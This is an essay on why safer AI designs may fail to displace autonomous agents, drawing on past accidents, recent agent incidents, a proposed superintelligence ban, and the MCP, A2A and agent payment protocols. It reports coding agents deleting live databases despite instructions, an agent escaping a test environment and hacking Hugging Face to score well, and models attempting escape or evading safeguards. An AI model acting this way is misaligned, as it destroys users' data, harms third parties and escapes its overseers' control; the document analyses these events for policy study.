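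AI's speed could make the switch to a safer design faster, but also harder. A vendor can update software for thousands of customers in a day, whereas railroads had to refit about a million cars. But the railroads took seven years to comply after their law passed, and in that time AI would go through many generations of models and agents could gain much wider powers. Norway could let its old petrol cars wear out over 15 or 20 years because each one did only a little more damage. Governments might not be willing to wait that long to replace agents that could cause a serious accident at any time.

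## Historical cases in which an accident did or did not bring in a safer design

Lorenzo Coffin and his allies campaigned for years before Congress passed a law on railway couplers, but a single disaster can put a safety problem at the top of a legislature's agenda within days. After major accidents, governments and companies have variously ordered a safer design, repaired the old one and kept using it, or abandoned the technology. AI agents have begun to cause accidents too, though most have been small.

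### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the standard account of such moments in the 1980s by interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that normally run separately. In the problem stream, officials and the public come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and changes of government. A policy window opens when somebody can join all three, an opportunity that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting.

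Kingdon built on a 1972 theory of organizations that describes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). The measure that passes after an accident may therefore be one that its supporters already wanted for other reasons. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) emphasize that attention can jump to a new problem quickly, but that proposals go through a slow process of "softening" before enough specialists and politicians consider them workable.

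This account is easy to apply in hindsight, since anyone can find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician behind a law that passed. Accidents that did not lead to a safer design are a better test of it.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, sudden calamities that political scientists call focusing events. According to a summary of this line of work on MIT OpenCourseWare, suddenness matters because groups in power have less time to present the event in a way that suits them, and because advocacy groups mobilize more people. Visible damage also matters. The effects of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island were invisible, and the accident changed less in a debate that was already polarized.

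### Tankers after the Exxon Valdez

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years without passing it, but in August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against. The act required new tankers to have a double hull, which puts a second steel wall between the cargo and the sea. Existing single-hull tankers had to leave American waters between 1995 and 2010, on a schedule based on age and size, with some exceptions until 2015.

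Shipbuilders already made gas and chemical carriers with double hulls, so the safer design was available. The United States had proposed double bottoms for oil tankers at international conferences in 1973 and 1978, but other governments rejected them. The long schedule also reduced the burden on shipowners by letting them keep most vessels until they were fairly old.

Other countries moved more slowly and sped up only after more accidents. Governments agreed on an international phase-out in 1992, then brought its dates forward after the Erika broke up off France in 1999 and again after the Prestige sank off Spain in 2002. This fits Birkland's later book, which attributes improvement after disasters to experience accumulated from earlier ones, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*.

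The American law removed one entrenched design but entrenched its successor, the double hull, a side effect that is relevant to AI. Engineers had proposed another design, the mid-deck tanker, which divides the cargo tanks horizontally so that water pressure holds much of the oil in if the bottom tears. International rules accepted it as an alternative to the double hull, but American rules did not, and few owners would build a tanker that could not call at American ports.

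### Reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors that year and closed the last three in April 2023. It could draw on a phase-out law that an earlier government had passed in 2002. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident, but it reversed that decision under pressure from a large anti-nuclear movement and a state election two weeks away.

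Japan had also shut down every reactor by May 2012. But the country imports nearly all its fuel, and its utilities still owned dozens of usable reactors. A new regulator required better protection against earthquakes, tsunamis and power failures. Utilities restarted the first reactor under these rules in 2015 and had restarted 14 by the end of 2025.

Neither Germany nor Japan replaced its reactors with a safer kind. Reactors that can cool themselves for three days without outside power were on the market, and China was already building some. But Germany wanted no reactors at all, and Japan could modify its existing ones for much less money. For a safer design to replace an older one, it therefore has to be available, and someone in power has to prefer it both to abandoning the technology and to modifying what is already in use.

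### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Boeing changed the program so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration let the plane fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, and required its pilots to train in a simulator.

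Critics' more basic complaint was that Boeing had put large new engines on a 1960s airframe instead of designing a new aircraft, partly so that airlines could keep their 737 pilots with little retraining. Boeing added MCAS to make the new version handle like the old one. A new aircraft would have taken most of a decade to develop, and the only comparable rival, Airbus's A320neo, had a waiting list of several years. Airlines mostly waited for the repair, and Ryanair ordered 75 more of the planes within weeks of regulators clearing them to fly.

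The crashes also led Congress to require a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings by importance, on any airliner certified after December 2022. Boeing lobbied for an exemption for two versions of the MAX that were going to miss the deadline, and its chief executive said that the company might cancel one of them. In December 2022, less than four years after the second crash, Congress granted the exemption in exchange for smaller safety changes.

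The repair to MCAS seems to have worked, since the system has not caused another crash. A patch can be the right response if engineers know exactly what went wrong.

### CrowdStrike and the core of Windows

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Its software ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Security companies wanted kernel access because it let them see and stop attacks early.

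Apple had begun moving to a safer design in 2019, without waiting for an accident. It started taking security products out of the kernel, the core of its Mac operating system. Microsoft said that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission obliged it to give outside security companies the same access as its own products. After the outage, Microsoft met with those companies and began work on a way for their products to run outside the kernel. ESET, a Slovak security firm, said that kernel access should remain an option.

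After the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft patched the existing design first. From April 2025, it required its security partners to release updates in stages, so that a bad one would reach few machines. The new design reached private testing with partners in July 2025, a year after the outage. CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers. The accident led few customers to leave, but it prompted Microsoft, which owns the platform, to develop a replacement, and Microsoft could keep working on it after public attention had faded.

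### What AI agents have destroyed so far

Most of the publicized failures of deployed agents are deletions:

- In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive accepted the blame, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.
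- In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud system, interrupting a cost-reporting service in one region for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access rights, not the AI.
- In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the company was a startup called PocketOS, the agent had found an access key lying in the code, and the backups went too.
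- In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy. Backups restored only part of the data, and Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, drew a lesson about the price of unlimited permissions.
- In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's coming season, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* put the loss at months of work and noted that the agent had access to the production server.

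The accidents do not seem to have reduced the use of agents. Replit's annualized revenue rose from about $100 million in June 2025 to about $150 million in September, a period that included its accident. The later failures mostly affected one customer each, so they would barely be visible in a vendor's sales.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, reported a survey in which most firms said an agent had affected their business or customers in this way. Both figures need some caution, because Cyera sells protection against the problem it is counting, and "gone rogue" can cover anything from a wrong email to a lost database.

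The most serious incident came from a test rather than a product in use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, later described hundreds of agents that coordinated on a message board and hacked Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, including a leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images and a breach of an Australian government website.

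That total partly reflects how much the companies test. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs designed so that escaping was the only way to finish the task. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 attempts. Most of the incidents under investigation are not known to have done harm outside the laboratory.

By Birkland's criteria, these are weak focusing events. The deletions had few victims, and the Hugging Face breach caused no visible damage comparable to an oil-covered beach. Companies also have more time to explain tens of thousands of incidents that emerge over several months than they would have to explain one sudden disaster.

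### Why blame matters

A safer design benefits from an accident only if people blame the old design. In most of the deletions, people instead blamed access rights or missing backups, which a customer can fix in an afternoon. A system built on Scientist AI might not have prevented these losses either. Confusing a live database with a test copy looks like an honest mistake, which LawZero's safety case does not cover, and a system with unlimited permissions can do a lot of damage by mistake.

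The Hugging Face breach is much better evidence for Bengio's diagnosis. The agents attacked another company while trying to score well on a test, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Better access controls might have stopped the attack but would not have changed the agents' goal.

Some of the response has favored new designs. LawZero cited "recent incidents" as evidence of the risks when it announced its funding from Canada and Germany, eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The two governments would probably have needed longer than that to negotiate such a sum from scratch, so the incidents may have contributed to the grant without being its main cause. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and AI executives called for a slowdown and stronger regulation.

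Far more companies offered patches. Hof (2026), in *More agents go rogue*, linked to announcements that seven security vendors made within ten days in September. Exaforce had added a kill switch for agents, and Cohesity had added a way to undo agents' actions. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly advised firms to limit agents' autonomy, contain failures and plan for recovery. These measures are cheap, available now and compatible with the agents firms already have. Hof also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that same week.

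Even a partly effective patch makes a later replacement harder to justify. In the earlier accident example, a safer design cut a firm's yearly risk from 2% to 0.2% and cost it $0.5 million a year in earnings. Suppose a patch first cuts the risk to 0.8% at almost no cost. The safer design then removes only another 0.6 percentage points, and the liability needed to justify it rises from about $28 million to about $83 million. If the patch does cut the risk that far, the weaker case for switching is partly justified. But if firms overestimate the patch, they will undervalue the safer design. AI executives told Mills that the latest models often get past safeguards using techniques no human had thought of, which makes a list of forbidden actions a poor defense.

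Large vendors may also gain from an accident. Frightened customers will prefer a supplier that can pay for damage, pass an audit and provide support at any hour. Established companies are natural partners for add-on controls. In September, Okta, which manages companies' logins, formed an alliance on agent security with Amazon's cloud business and CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike was trusted to protect customers from other companies' software even though its own update had crashed millions of computers two years earlier.

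I therefore expect the next serious failure to strengthen guardrails first. LawZero could benefit if its predictor is ready to serve as a guardrail. A new agent built around an honest predictor is less likely to benefit, unless investigators trace the failure to goals that the failed agent acquired in training and that no change to its permissions would have removed.

### A ban drafted in advance

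Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on superintelligence on September 3, 2026. Their call followed what *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) described as a string of AI-powered cyberattacks. Three weeks later they had a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders had already been the first member of Congress to call for a halt to data-center construction, so he fits Kingdon's description of an advocate who already has a cause and gets a chance to advance it when others have an accident.

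*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who tried to get around the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown.

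A ban of this kind might not help a safer design. The summary defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, with no exception for systems without goals. A non-agentic predictor that was good enough at science could therefore be illegal, even if it was honest. During the pause, LawZero might also have to stop training any model advanced enough to compete with today's agents.

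The pause could still help LawZero indirectly. Scott (2026) argues in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that slowing the release of unsafe models would allow time to develop AI that is safe by design. In Arthur's terms, the pause would stop the agents' lead from growing while the safer design was being built. This works only if the pause stops work on the leading agents but not on the safer design, for example by exempting research on designs that meet some published standard.

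The bill has little chance of passing for now. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, notes that Republicans controlled Congress and had struggled to agree on much milder rules, while President Trump resisted more oversight. California's governor signed an order in September to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The state could move quickly because it had already passed the law. The federal bill may matter more later, because legislators could take it up after a worse accident, much as Germany's 2002 law made its 2011 decision easier.

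### Opposition from established companies

Boeing asked for and got an exemption from one design rule, but it never campaigned against aviation safety. AI companies could similarly support oversight in general but resist a rule that would make their main product obsolete. According to Cappelletti, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all asking for more government oversight than Trump wanted in September 2026. Rules that consist of tests and reports are fairly inexpensive for a large developer, which can spread the expense over many customers.

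Some in the AI industry already spend money to oppose stricter rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, backs candidates who favor light national regulation of AI. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, complained that the Trump administration had opened no investigation and ordered no recall, and hinted that donations and investments were the reason. He offered no evidence. Trump's enthusiasm for AI and fear of losing ground to China could explain the inaction just as well.

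Governments can reduce opposition to a phase-out by compensating the companies affected. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay its nuclear operators about €2.4 billion for closing their plants early. The tanker law gave owners time instead of money, but giving time to the vendors of dangerous AI agents would be less safe.

### Whether the safer design must come first

These accidents suggest that when attention is high, people choose from the designs already available. Congress could order double hulls because shipyards knew how to build them. Airlines had no better aircraft in 2019, so they waited for a repaired one. Windows is a partial exception because Microsoft started designing its replacement after the outage. But Apple had already shown that the idea worked and a single company could carry it out.

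A law can also require something nobody can yet build. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission limits that existing cars could not meet, and manufacturers responded with the catalytic converter, though only after winning delays. Regulators could measure car exhaust, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI agent has hidden goals.

*Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, 2026) covered LawZero's safety case on July 3, less than three weeks before the Hugging Face breach became public. LawZero therefore had a published argument to show governments, but no product to show customers. It won funding but no market share, roughly as Kingdon's account would predict.

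A safer design that isn't ready when one accident happens may get another chance after a later one, as safer tankers did after the Erika and the Prestige. Suppose that accidents serious enough to change policy happen at random, once every four years on average, and that a safer agent is three years away. The chance that at least one happens before the agent is ready is 1 − e^(−3/4), or about 53%. By the time of a later accident, however, the response to the early one will have changed the market. Firms will have bought patches, auditors will have written checklists around them, and a ban may have stopped work on the safer design.

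Supporters of a safer design could prepare for an early accident by drafting a rule that would allow the design. The tanker law's fixed dates are a useful model, but its double-hull requirement kept out a design that might have been as good. A rule that limited the rate of serious harm would let any safe system compete, but it would depend on an agreed test for safer AI, which does not yet exist.

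## Records of deployed agents: the protocols MCP and A2A

Firms keep connecting agents to their software while safer designs are still in development. Many of these connections use one of two open protocols, which are published rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. Each new connection makes a different design harder to introduce if the protocols suit only agents, but if other systems can use them too, a later design could use the connections firms built for agents.

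### How an agent calls a tool through MCP

An MCP host is the application that contains the model, such as the chat program Claude Desktop, and it does the work of the harness. A server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of the shop's orders. Inside the host, a component called the client exchanges messages with the server. When the email about the broken kettle arrives, a call goes roughly like this:

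1. The client requests the server's list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
2. The host gives the model the email and the tool descriptions.
3. The model chooses a tool, perhaps one named "find order", and fills in the customer's email address.
4. The client sends the server a request containing the tool's name and the address.
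5. The server finds the order and returns it. The host passes the result to the model, which chooses the next step.

Some calls need a person's consent. In an example from the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server responds to a request with the question "Delete 3 files?" The client asks the user, then resends the original request with the answer attached. The server receives only the answer, so it cannot verify that the client asked a person.

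Other calls take too long for the client to wait for the result. An optional extension called Tasks lets the server immediately return an identifier, which the client can use later to check progress, supply more information or cancel the job.

### How one agent hands work to another through A2A

A tool call works well for a job with fixed inputs, but some jobs need discussion. Suppose the shop's agent has to claim the price of the kettle from the courier, whose own agent handles damage claims. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the marketing news site PPC Land, describes the steps of such an exchange.

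The shop's agent first fetches the courier's Agent Card from a standard address on the courier's website. The card is a short file that lists what the courier's agent can do, where to send messages and how to log in. The card lists damage claims, so the shop's agent logs in and sends a message about the kettle. The courier's agent can reply at once or open a task with its own identifier, which the shop's agent can use to follow the claim for as long as it takes.

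The task starts as "submitted" and then becomes "working". If the courier's agent needs a photograph of the box, it changes the state to "input required", and the task pauses until the shop's agent sends one. If it needs access to the shop's packing records, it changes the state to "auth required" and waits for credentials. The task ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected" and then accepts no more messages. The result might be a document in which the courier agrees to pay $80.

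A person can step in at either pause, but A2A does not require it. If the shop's agent already has the photograph and the credentials, it can answer both requests itself without anyone at the shop seeing the claim.

### How the protocols spread

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's creators, says people adopted the protocol because the alternative was miserable, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). Without a shared protocol, programmers had to connect every AI application to every tool separately, which could mean 10,000 connections for 20 applications and 500 tools. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one connection, for a total of 520.

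Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, in June. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic gave it MCP. A2A joined MCP there in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026).

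Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell competing agents, but all belong to the new foundation. This fits the model by Chen and colleagues, which predicts compatibility among firms of similar size. The vendors' shared membership also makes it hard for any one of them to close the protocols to newcomers. However, the foundation's launch announcement, Agentic AI Foundation (2025), does not include LawZero among the 49 members it lists. Companies that sell or use agents will therefore have most of the influence over which features are added next.

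The organizations behind the protocols have published several measures of growth:

| Measure | 2025 | April 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP downloads per month | No firmly dated figure | Over 110 million | Over 400 million (July) |
| Members of the Agentic AI Foundation | 49 (December) | 170 | Over 250 (August) |
| Organizations supporting A2A | Over 50 (April) | Over 150 | Over 150 (August) |

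The July download figure comes from Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported the August membership. It also reported that the foundation had started with fewer than 40 members, which conflicts with the 49 named at the launch. The April A2A figures come from the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

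Sources give two dates for another figure, 97 million MCP downloads a month. Doolpa's *Model Context Protocol Hits 97 Million Monthly Downloads (March 2026)* (2026) puts it in March 2026, and other accounts in December 2025. Anthropic described its July figure as a fourfold increase during 2026, which implies about 100 million a month at the start of the year. That fits December slightly better but does not rule out March.

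### Declared support and actual use

These numbers measure interest in the protocols better than they measure use. The downloads are of software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code that programmers add to their own programs. Soria Parra noted that OpenAI's agent kit and LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, both include MCP automatically. A programmer who installs either one adds to the count without necessarily using MCP. Automated systems can also download the same code every time they rebuild a program. Monthly downloads seem to have grown only about 10% between January and April 2026 and then more than tripled by late July. The number of working connections is unlikely to have changed that abruptly.

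Individual companies provide better evidence of use. At a conference in April, Uber's engineers reported more than 1,500 agents active each month and more than 60,000 agent runs a week. Uber has over 10,000 internal services, and its engineers built software that automatically turns them into MCP tools, using a language model to write the descriptions. One of Uber's agents produces about 1,800 code changes a week. Anthropic reported in July that its directory for Claude listed over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people used every day.

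Public counts probably miss much of MCP's use. The Agentic AI Foundation counted more than 10,000 published servers in December 2025, but Soria Parra said that the most important servers are private and connect AI to customer records, internal documents and company databases. At Anthropic, employees make most use of the servers for the company's knowledge base and its Slack messages.

For A2A, the gap between declared support and visible use is much wider. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for Agent Cards at 22,341 web addresses belonging to companies that offer programming interfaces. Of the 20,185 that responded, 65 had a card, or about 0.3%. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports that the protocol's public code repository had 25,221 stars, a rough measure of programmers' interest.

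Lane judged that only 10 of the 65 cards followed the standard, but that test was probably too strict. It penalized cards for using the field name "supportedInterfaces", which is correct in version 1.0 according to *A2A v1.0*, the Agentic AI Foundation's upgrade guide for programmers.

Cards have become more common since then. By September, the catalog that Lane works on, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, listed 421 providers with a card, up from 65, but it may have covered more websites by then, so the increase does not give a growth rate. In November, *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (Lane, 2026) referred to 934 cards that met the standard. But *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (Lane, 2026) reported that most of the companies in that series had only a generic, single-skill card supplied by the service that hosts their documentation.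 A company could have such a card without having an agent that does any work for outsiders.

Rijo reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. With so few firms, the share in a much larger group could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%, even if the 22 were a random sample of it.

Searches of public websites also miss private uses of A2A. Huawei has made it the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside other companies' apps. The cloud data company Eon uses it within a single product. Eon's engineers moved three specialized agents out of their main program and connected them through A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. They would choose A2A again, though they found that it did not pass along the identity of the person asking, or enough about where an answer came from for someone else to check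 it.

MCP is therefore well established, at least among companies that build agents. A2A has broad backing from large vendors, but there is little public evidence that agents from different companies often use it to work together. In Arthur's terms, a lead in supporters matters only if those supporters make the protocol more useful to each new user, and an organization that has endorsed A2A without connecting an agent adds almost nothing to its usefulness.

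### Whether the protocols favor agents

Much of what firms build around the protocols is useful mainly to software that acts on its own. A clerk who already looks up orders on a screen gains nothing from a tool description written for a language model. Such descriptions can be long. They once filled 22% of the text that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could take in at a time, until Anthropic changed it to search for tools as needed.

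Permissions are also moving toward less human involvement. Anthropic now lets an administrator approve a connection once for a whole organization, so employees have it from their first login. The Agentic AI Foundation presents A2A as a way for agents to delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff". If a firm replaced its agents with a predictor that only advised its clerks, it would lose much of the value of these complementary assets.

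But the protocols do not require the software at either end to have goals. According to its documentation, Model Context Protocol (MCP) "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs" (large language models). The caller does not even need a model. The Agentic AI Foundation demonstrates a tool call with curl, a command-line program for sending web requests. The shop's order database would return the same record to an agent, a fixed script or a system built around an honest predictor, as long as each had permission to see it.

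The July version of MCP also began to retire "sampling", a feature that let a server request text from the client's language model. A predictor that returns only probabilities could not have supplied that text well. Sampling was already optional, so removing it will help such a predictor only a little, but it makes MCP less dependent on one kind of AI.

A2A assumes more, since its purpose is to connect agents. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the protocol's users as "autonomous AI agents". But the agent that sends a task sees only what the other side returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools, so the courier's card could lead to an AI agent, an ordinary program or human clerks.

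Some companies already use Agent Cards for things other than A2A agents. Lane found that the cards of Pydantic, a software company, and of an archive of concerts by the band Phish both lead to MCP servers. Another card in the catalog advertises "no-model services", such as converting files from one format to another.

The agent that sends the task is harder to replace. The shop's agent has to decide whether a claim is worth making, find the right courier and respond when the task pauses. A fixed script could send the first message, but it would probably fail when the courier asked for something unexpected. A predictor without goals could estimate whether the claim would succeed, but a clerk or another program would have to pursue the claim. A new agent built around the predictor could fill the role if LawZero or someone else manages to build one.

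The secrecy that would let a safer system join an A2A network would also hide its main advantage, because the shop cannot tell from the courier's replies which design produced them. Version 1.0 of A2A added signed Agent Cards, which let the shop verify who issued a card but not whether the system behind it is safe. A courier that paid more for a safer design would therefore need other evidence, such as an independent audit, to win customers on safety.

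Arthur's model can show how much a shared protocol might matter. In the earlier example, the buyer's preference for the safer design (b − a) was 40 units, each adopter added 0.5 units (s), and lock-in required a lead of more than 80. Suppose now that a share c of the benefit from each adopter comes through a protocol that both technologies can use. An adopter of either one then adds c × 0.5 units to the other as well. Only the rest of the benefit favors the leader, so lock-in requires a lead of more than

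(b − a)/(s(1 − c)).

If c is 0.8, this is 40/(0.5 × 0.2), or 400 adopters instead of 80. If c is 1, no lead is large enough. The numbers are invented, but they show why a widely used protocol can weaken the lock-in of the products that use it. The protocol may become very hard to replace, as the standard railway coupler is now, but a newcomer that can use the protocol does not need to replace it.

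c depends on the version of the safer design. An agent built around an honest predictor could use nearly all the tools that firms have connected through MCP, so c would be high. An adviser could use the tools that look things up but not those that make payments or send messages. Engineers might use adapters to fit such systems into existing software, but the adapters would have to do more than make messages compatible.

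### Breaking changes in 2026

Both protocols changed in 2026 in ways that broke existing software. This is evidence about lock-in, because a protocol that nobody dares to change would be a much greater obstacle to a new design.

Before July 2026, an MCP client had to open a session with a server, and all its later requests had to reach the same copy of that server or one that shared its records. This was awkward for companies that ran many copies. The version released on July 28 removed sessions and the opening exchange of messages (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. For a job with several steps, the server can issue an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model includes in later calls.

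Developers had ten weeks to test the change between the release candidate in May and the final version. Developers who had used an earlier, experimental version of Tasks had to rewrite that part of their software. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) described the effect on advertising technology companies.

A2A's version 1.0, finalized in March 2026, renamed the operations, the task states and parts of the Agent Card. The task state "working", for example, became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". Ghumare wrote in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that almost everything in the guides from 2025, including one of his own, was "now wrong at the field level". The new SDKs have a compatibility mode for the previous version, 0.3, so firms can upgrade gradually. The JavaScript SDK was not ready until July 22, four months after the specification.

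Users do not always follow such changes. A2A moved the standard address of the Agent Card in July 2025. When Lane checked a year later, 15 of the 65 providers still had their card at the old address, where current software does not look for it. Lane blames the lack of feedback, since a company gets no warning if other agents cannot find its card. A company whose payments stopped working would presumably notice much sooner.

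These changes show that a few organizations can still alter protocols that thousands of developers use. Many developers can adopt a new version of MCP largely by updating their SDK. Upgrading also took limited effort because the changes affected the form of the messages and not the work that firms use agents for. A firm that upgraded in July kept the same agent, tools and staff. The upgrades are therefore weak evidence that firms would accept a different kind of AI.

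Changes this large may also become rarer. MCP's developers wrote that they do not want breaking changes to be the norm, and the July release came with new rules for retiring features. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) proposed the rules in April, and they are now final. An active feature is first deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on it, before it is removed.

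Under the rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a deprecated feature must remain for at least twelve months after the release of the version that deprecates it. Sampling was deprecated on July 28, 2026, so it can be removed no earlier than July 28, 2027, and only by a separate decision.

The rule has exceptions. Zuplo, which sells API management software, notes that urgent security problems can shorten the wait to 90 days. An older method of sending messages, which the project had described as deprecated before the rule existed, has a waiting period of only three months. Zuplo also points out that sessions never went through this process, because the July version deleted them outright. The largest change in MCP's history therefore does not show how the rule works, and no feature has yet completed the process.

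The rule would both help and hinder a safer design that arrives in a few years. The design's developers could connect to MCP with some confidence that their work would not break within months, and they could propose new features as optional extensions without waiting for the core protocol to change. But if they needed a change to the core, such as requiring every payment request to include an estimate of possible harm, they would have to persuade the companies that govern MCP. Those companies would weigh the benefit against the disruption to all the agents already using MCP, which grows with every new connection.

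## Records of deployed agents: payments, identity, computing and contracts

Connecting an agent to a tool through MCP costs fairly little. Companies are spending far more on payment schemes, hosting and data centers, much of it on the assumption that AI will act without a person approving each step. The more of this spending would be wasted by switching to a safer design, the more it discourages firms from switching.

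Economists call this asset specificity, a concept that Oliver Williamson used to explain why firms merge or sign long contracts. One way to measure it is

1 − (value in the next best use)/(value in the current use).

Suppose a payment system is worth $100,000 to the shop while an agent uses it, but only $20,000 if clerks use it with advice from a non-agentic predictor. Its specificity, the share of its value lost in the switch, is 0.8. A laptop that is just as useful to the clerks as it was to the agent has a specificity of zero. The owners of highly specific assets lose the most from a change of design, so they have the most reason to resist one.

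### Payments with nobody at the checkout

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a buyer has authorized. Worldline, a payments company, gives the example of a customer who wants a new pair of sneakers the moment they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. In the current version of AP2, the purchase works roughly like this:

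1. The customer signs "open" mandates that set the product, the shop and the price limit, and that authorize a digital key held by the agent.
2. On release day, the agent finds the sneakers at €230 and uses its key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase.
3. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures and the limits, then charge the customer's card.
4. If the customer later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence.

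A customer who is present can approve the final basket. A predictor that only gave advice could help with that decision, so this form of mandate would still be useful. The unattended form needs software that completes the purchase. A fixed script could buy the sneakers, but probably not "a nice present for my sister". An agent built around an honest predictor could use either form, because AP2 checks whether a purchase fits the mandate, not how the software chose it.

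Banks and shops would lose little if unattended mandates fell out of use. PayPal says a mandate adds information to an ordinary card payment, such as whether a person was present, but does not change how the card networks process it.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in the same month as AP2. It was first used for purchases inside ChatGPT. Once a person confirms a purchase, Stripe issues a token that only the chosen seller can charge, up to a set amount. In March 2026, OpenAI scaled back purchasing inside ChatGPT and let sellers use their own checkouts.

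The card networks have many partners but few agent purchases so far. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live use in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months. But Visa's chief executive expected volumes to stay "very small" beside the rest of its business through 2027. In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents handled 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value, which would make the average agent purchase half the size of the average online purchase.

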